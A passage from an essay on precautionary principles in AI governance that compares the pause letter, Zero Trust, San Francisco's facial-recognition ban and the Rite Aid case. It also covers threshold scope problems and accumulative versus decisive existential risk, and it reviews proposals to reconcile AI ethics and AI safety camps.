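| Pause letter, 2023 | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control | Research on AI risks and companies' own warnings | A halt of at least six months to training beyond GPT-4 | Developers | Shared principle |
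| Zero Trust, 2023 | Discrimination, scams, lost privacy, concentrated power | Recorded harms and forecasts, but none needed about a particular system | Five bans, and proof before release for other systems | Companies | Rival principle |
| Case against scaling, 2021 | Bias, misleading text, energy use | Studies of existing models | Planning and documentation before building | Researchers and developers | Shared principle |
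| San Francisco's ban, 2019 | Racial injustice, constant monitoring | Past surveillance and a forecast | No facial recognition by city departments | No proof of accuracy can lift the ban | Rival principle |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | False accusations against shoppers | Recorded false matches | A five-year ban and deletion of data | The Federal Trade Commission | Prevention |

The harms described in the pause letter overlap with the critics' concerns more than the critics' reply suggests. The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, or risk losing control of civilisation. They also called for liability and a strong system of audits.

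The signatories of the Future of Life Institute letter set an unusually strict standard of proof. They ask for protocols that make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and a footnote cites as precedent an OECD principle that systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". The OECD's standard is much weaker, since a car that meets it may still kill its driver; people accept some risk in exchange for being able to drive. The signatories wanted a system's power to trigger the pause, before anyone had recorded a harm from it, but Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

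Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC were close to the signatories on the burden of proof. Their *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) would make companies prove that every large model is not harmful, including models less powerful than GPT-4 that nobody has claimed are harmful. The three groups did not want to leave the burden with "those who have already suffered harm", and they also listed medium- and longer-term threats, such as large-scale disruption of work. If the critics simply wanted more evidence than the signatories did, one would expect them to have been slower to restrict companies.

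Zero Trust and the call for a six-month pause differ more over remedies than over the burden of proof. A pause would leave the dominant cloud providers as powerful as before and do nothing about the five uses of AI that Zero Trust proposes to ban. A stronger argument that AI could cause extinction would not remove this disagreement, so Zero Trust supports the view that there are two principles, even though the two sides agree on the burden of proof.

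The case against scaling best supports the shared-principle reading. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues reasoned from existing models to larger ones, much as people who fear loss of control reason from today's agents to more capable ones. The argument about loss of control has more unproven steps, but that is a difference in the strength of the evidence rather than in the principle.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors supported its forecast with history, writing in the findings of *Administrative Code- Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) that surveillance had served "to intimidate and oppress certain communities" more than others. Like the digital-rights group EFF, the supervisors objected to constant monitoring as well as to errors. Someone who counts only mistaken arrests as damage and someone who also counts being watched will disagree about a system that makes no errors,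 whatever their evidence thresholds.

The Rite Aid case fits the prevention reading, since the Federal Trade Commission acted after shop staff had confronted innocent people. DAIR's reply to the pause letter described AI's harms as "real and present", and much of it fits this reading too. But Zero Trust, the case against scaling and San Francisco's ban go beyond preventing recorded harms. These cases are too few to show what critics usually do, but they do show that precaution is more than an occasional lapse from their usual position.

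People also want precaution for different reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes frustration at ignored early warnings; moral concern for health, the environment or future generations; and the search for a rational way to choose under uncertainty. Gebru's experience at Google gives her the first reason, while Price's low bar depends on the third. People with different reasons can support the same rule for years, then disagree about a case such as a danger that nobody has yet warned about.

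### How many decisions to judge at once

A principle can specify the damage, the evidence, the remedy and the burden of proof but still leave open whether to apply it to one AI system or to hundreds. The philosopher Johanna Thoma raised this problem of scope for precautionary principles in 2022, and another philosopher, Kate Vredenburgh, has applied it to AI.

Suppose a regulator will act only when the chance of a serious harm reaches 10%. Companies want to deploy 100 AI systems, each with a 1% chance of causing one. The regulator approves every system, because none comes near the threshold. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm is

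1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A regulator who considered all 100 systems together would have acted. The eleventh system takes deployments past the 10% mark, but it is no more dangerous than the tenth, so its developer can reasonably ask why it should be the one to stop. Real thresholds are usually vague, which makes it even easier to allow one more.

Looking ahead at each decision doesn't solve the problem. If the first 50 systems turn out to be harmless, the chance of a harm from the other 50 is about 39%, but the next one still adds only 1%, so a regulator who looks only at the next decision will never find a reason to stop.

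The 63% figure assumes that the systems fail independently. As with LabMD's patients, a shared cause changes the result. If all 100 systems use the same model, and there is a 1% chance that it has a flaw that makes them all fail, the chance of at least one harm is still 1%, but the flaw would cause 100 harms at once.

The decision threshold p* = C/H avoids the problem as long as costs and harms simply add up. Suppose each deployment brings a benefit of 2 and has a 1% chance of causing a harm of 100. The expected loss is 1 for one deployment and 100 for 100 deployments, which is half the benefit in both cases, so the formula permits the deployments whether they are judged one at a time or together. The problem arises for rules that require no action until a risk reaches a certain level, and many people understand precaution this way.

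Stefánsson proved that two ways of exempting small risks from a precautionary principle both lead to problems, given some technical conditions. One way is to ignore small differences in catastrophic risk. Suppose a government ignores differences below one percentage point and is choosing between three models with risks of 1%, 1.6% and 2.2%, each more useful than the last. It ignores the 0.6-point differences, so it prefers the second model to the first and the third to the second. But the third is 1.2 points riskier than the first, so it prefers the first to the third, which makes its preferences circular. A developer that compares each new model only with its predecessor would not notice this circularity.

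The other way is to ignore any catastrophic risk below a fixed level. This avoids the circularity, but the government can then no longer judge products or policies one at a time. It has to evaluate everything it will ever consider in one go, which Stefánsson says is not feasible.

The two camps often choose different scopes. The pause signatories worried about the whole race to build larger models, while the companies' duty of proof under Zero Trust applies to one system at a time. A company could meet that duty 100 times and still leave society with the 63% risk. San Francisco's supervisors judged a whole technology in one city, and New Jersey's cumulative-impact law makes officials consider the pollution a neighbourhood already has. More evidence about one system cannot determine which scope is right, so this is another way people with the same evidence threshold can reach opposite conclusions.

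Vredenburgh points out that a narrow scope may even favour deployment, because one medical system can do a lot of good while adding very little risk. The choice of scope may therefore depend on culture and politics. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will choose a scope broad enough to justify banning powerful AI, given how slowly governments have responded to climate change.

### Present harms on the way to catastrophe

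Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his worries about AI were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that the two kinds of worry are harder to separate than Hinton suggested. The literature usually treats existential risks as what she calls decisive risks, in which one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that gradually weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock it might once have survived.

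Her main example is set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and citizens who no longer trust what they read begin to riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

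Some harm-focused researchers had already linked present AI to catastrophe. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, who criticised the 2023 extinction statement, wrote that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by "accelerating trends of wealth and income inequality" and damaging the integrity of information. The pause letter's first footnote cites a 2022 paper by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. Dori-Hacohen objected to the letter even though she thought present AI could contribute to catastrophe.

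Accumulation matters because several harms together can raise the risk of collapse by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the annual chance of an unrecoverable collapse is 0.1%, and each of five kinds of harm, including manipulation and surveillance, doubles it. Each alone would raise the chance by 0.1 percentage points, so adding up their separate effects gives an increase of 0.5 points. But all five together raise it to 3.2%, an increase of 3.1 points. In this case, even the formula p* = C/H gives the wrong answer if a regulator applies it to one harm at a time, because the effects multiply.

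Nobody has measured whether real harms multiply in this way. Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations and better methods of measurement. She considers the accumulative hypothesis no less plausible than the decisive one, but her scenario only describes how a collapse could happen, not how likely it is. Its trigger, blackouts on three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society.

She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is evidence of how far a shock can spread, but societies recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Her proposed path, like the one Loi and colleagues describe from human rights violations to collapse, has several untested steps.

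The distinction is still useful for choosing remedies. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, similar to nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she wants many bodies to monitor different parts of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system.

Vredenburgh explains why waiting for a warning may fail in the accumulative case. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks gradually kept less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small problems did not lead to failures that would have prompted stricter rules. The system appeared sound until reserves were too low to absorb a shock. Central banks now run stress tests to calculate how banks would cope with a sudden crisis. A health ministry could test whether hospitals could still treat patients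 if their AI systems failed during a power cut, without first having to decide whether such a failure might contribute to the end of civilisation.

### Attempts at reconciliation

If present harms are steps towards catastrophe, both camps have a reason to reduce them. Several people had already looked for common ground. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, signed the critics' FAccT statement in June 2023. According to VentureBeat, she also shared her working group's view that both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" deserve urgent attention.

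Sætra and Danaher propose that the camps borrow companies' methods for managing risk. A company charts each risk by likelihood and impact, then decides whether to tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it (for instance, by buying insurance) or stop the activity. Its response should be proportionate to the risk and fit with its other responses. Sætra and Danaher imagine a chemical manufacturer with one executive who worries about spills and another who thinks the whole business is unsustainable. Competent managers would plan for both problems and wouldn't ask either executive to keep quiet.

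This method could help when people disagree about likelihood. A critic could argue that an advocate had overstated the likelihood of extinction on the chart, and they could discuss the evidence. The method is less useful when they disagree about what belongs on the chart or who should draw it. Anyone who places extinction and racial discrimination on the same scale of impact has already accepted that one can be traded against the other. The method therefore works best if the two sides share one principle.

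Sætra and Danaher recognise this difficulty. Some critics see measuring risk as political, because whoever chooses which risks to study favours some people's concerns over others. Emily Bender has said that people who focus on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, partly because they arrived late and overlooked earlier work.

Häggström, whose sympathies are mostly with AI safety, expected equal hostility on both sides but found that calls for the other camp to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. This does not show that the ethicists are unreasonable, because researchers who believe they are losing attention have more reason to complain than those who are gaining it.

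Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, whom Sætra and Danaher discuss, make the more modest proposal that the camps cooperate on a few policies both want, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI, without having to agree on the reasons. Such an alliance does not need a shared principle, but it may end when the two sides want different tests from the same auditor and there is time for only one.

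Critics can also object to how Kasirzadeh's distinction would unite the camps. If discrimination matters because it weakens society before a catastrophe, its victims seem to matter only as warning signs. Suppose a hospital's algorithm gives Black patients less care than they need, and nobody finds out. Public trust does not fall, so the algorithm may add nothing to the risk of collapse, but the patients still become sicker. The computer scientist Mark Riedl similarly complained that the extinction statement's focus implied other harms "are not happening or are not of consequence".

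Kasirzadeh wants governments to deal with short-term and long-term risks together, and she does not claim that present harms matter only because of where they might lead. The objection applies to people who use her argument to rank present harms by how much they contribute to a collapse. A government can avoid this ranking by giving a mistreated patient the same right to a remedy whether or not the mistreatment threatens anyone else. It can then use records of these cases to look for wider dangers.

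Vredenburgh describes a worse way of treating victims as warnings. Some philosophers think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban on dangerous AI. A regulator who believed this might enforce safety rules loosely, hoping for an accident bad enough to change public opinion but not bad enough to destroy humanity. The regulator would be using the people hurt merely as a means of protecting everyone else. On some moral views, a regulator who enforced the rules loosely only to encourage economic growth would not be using them this way, even though the same people would get hurt.
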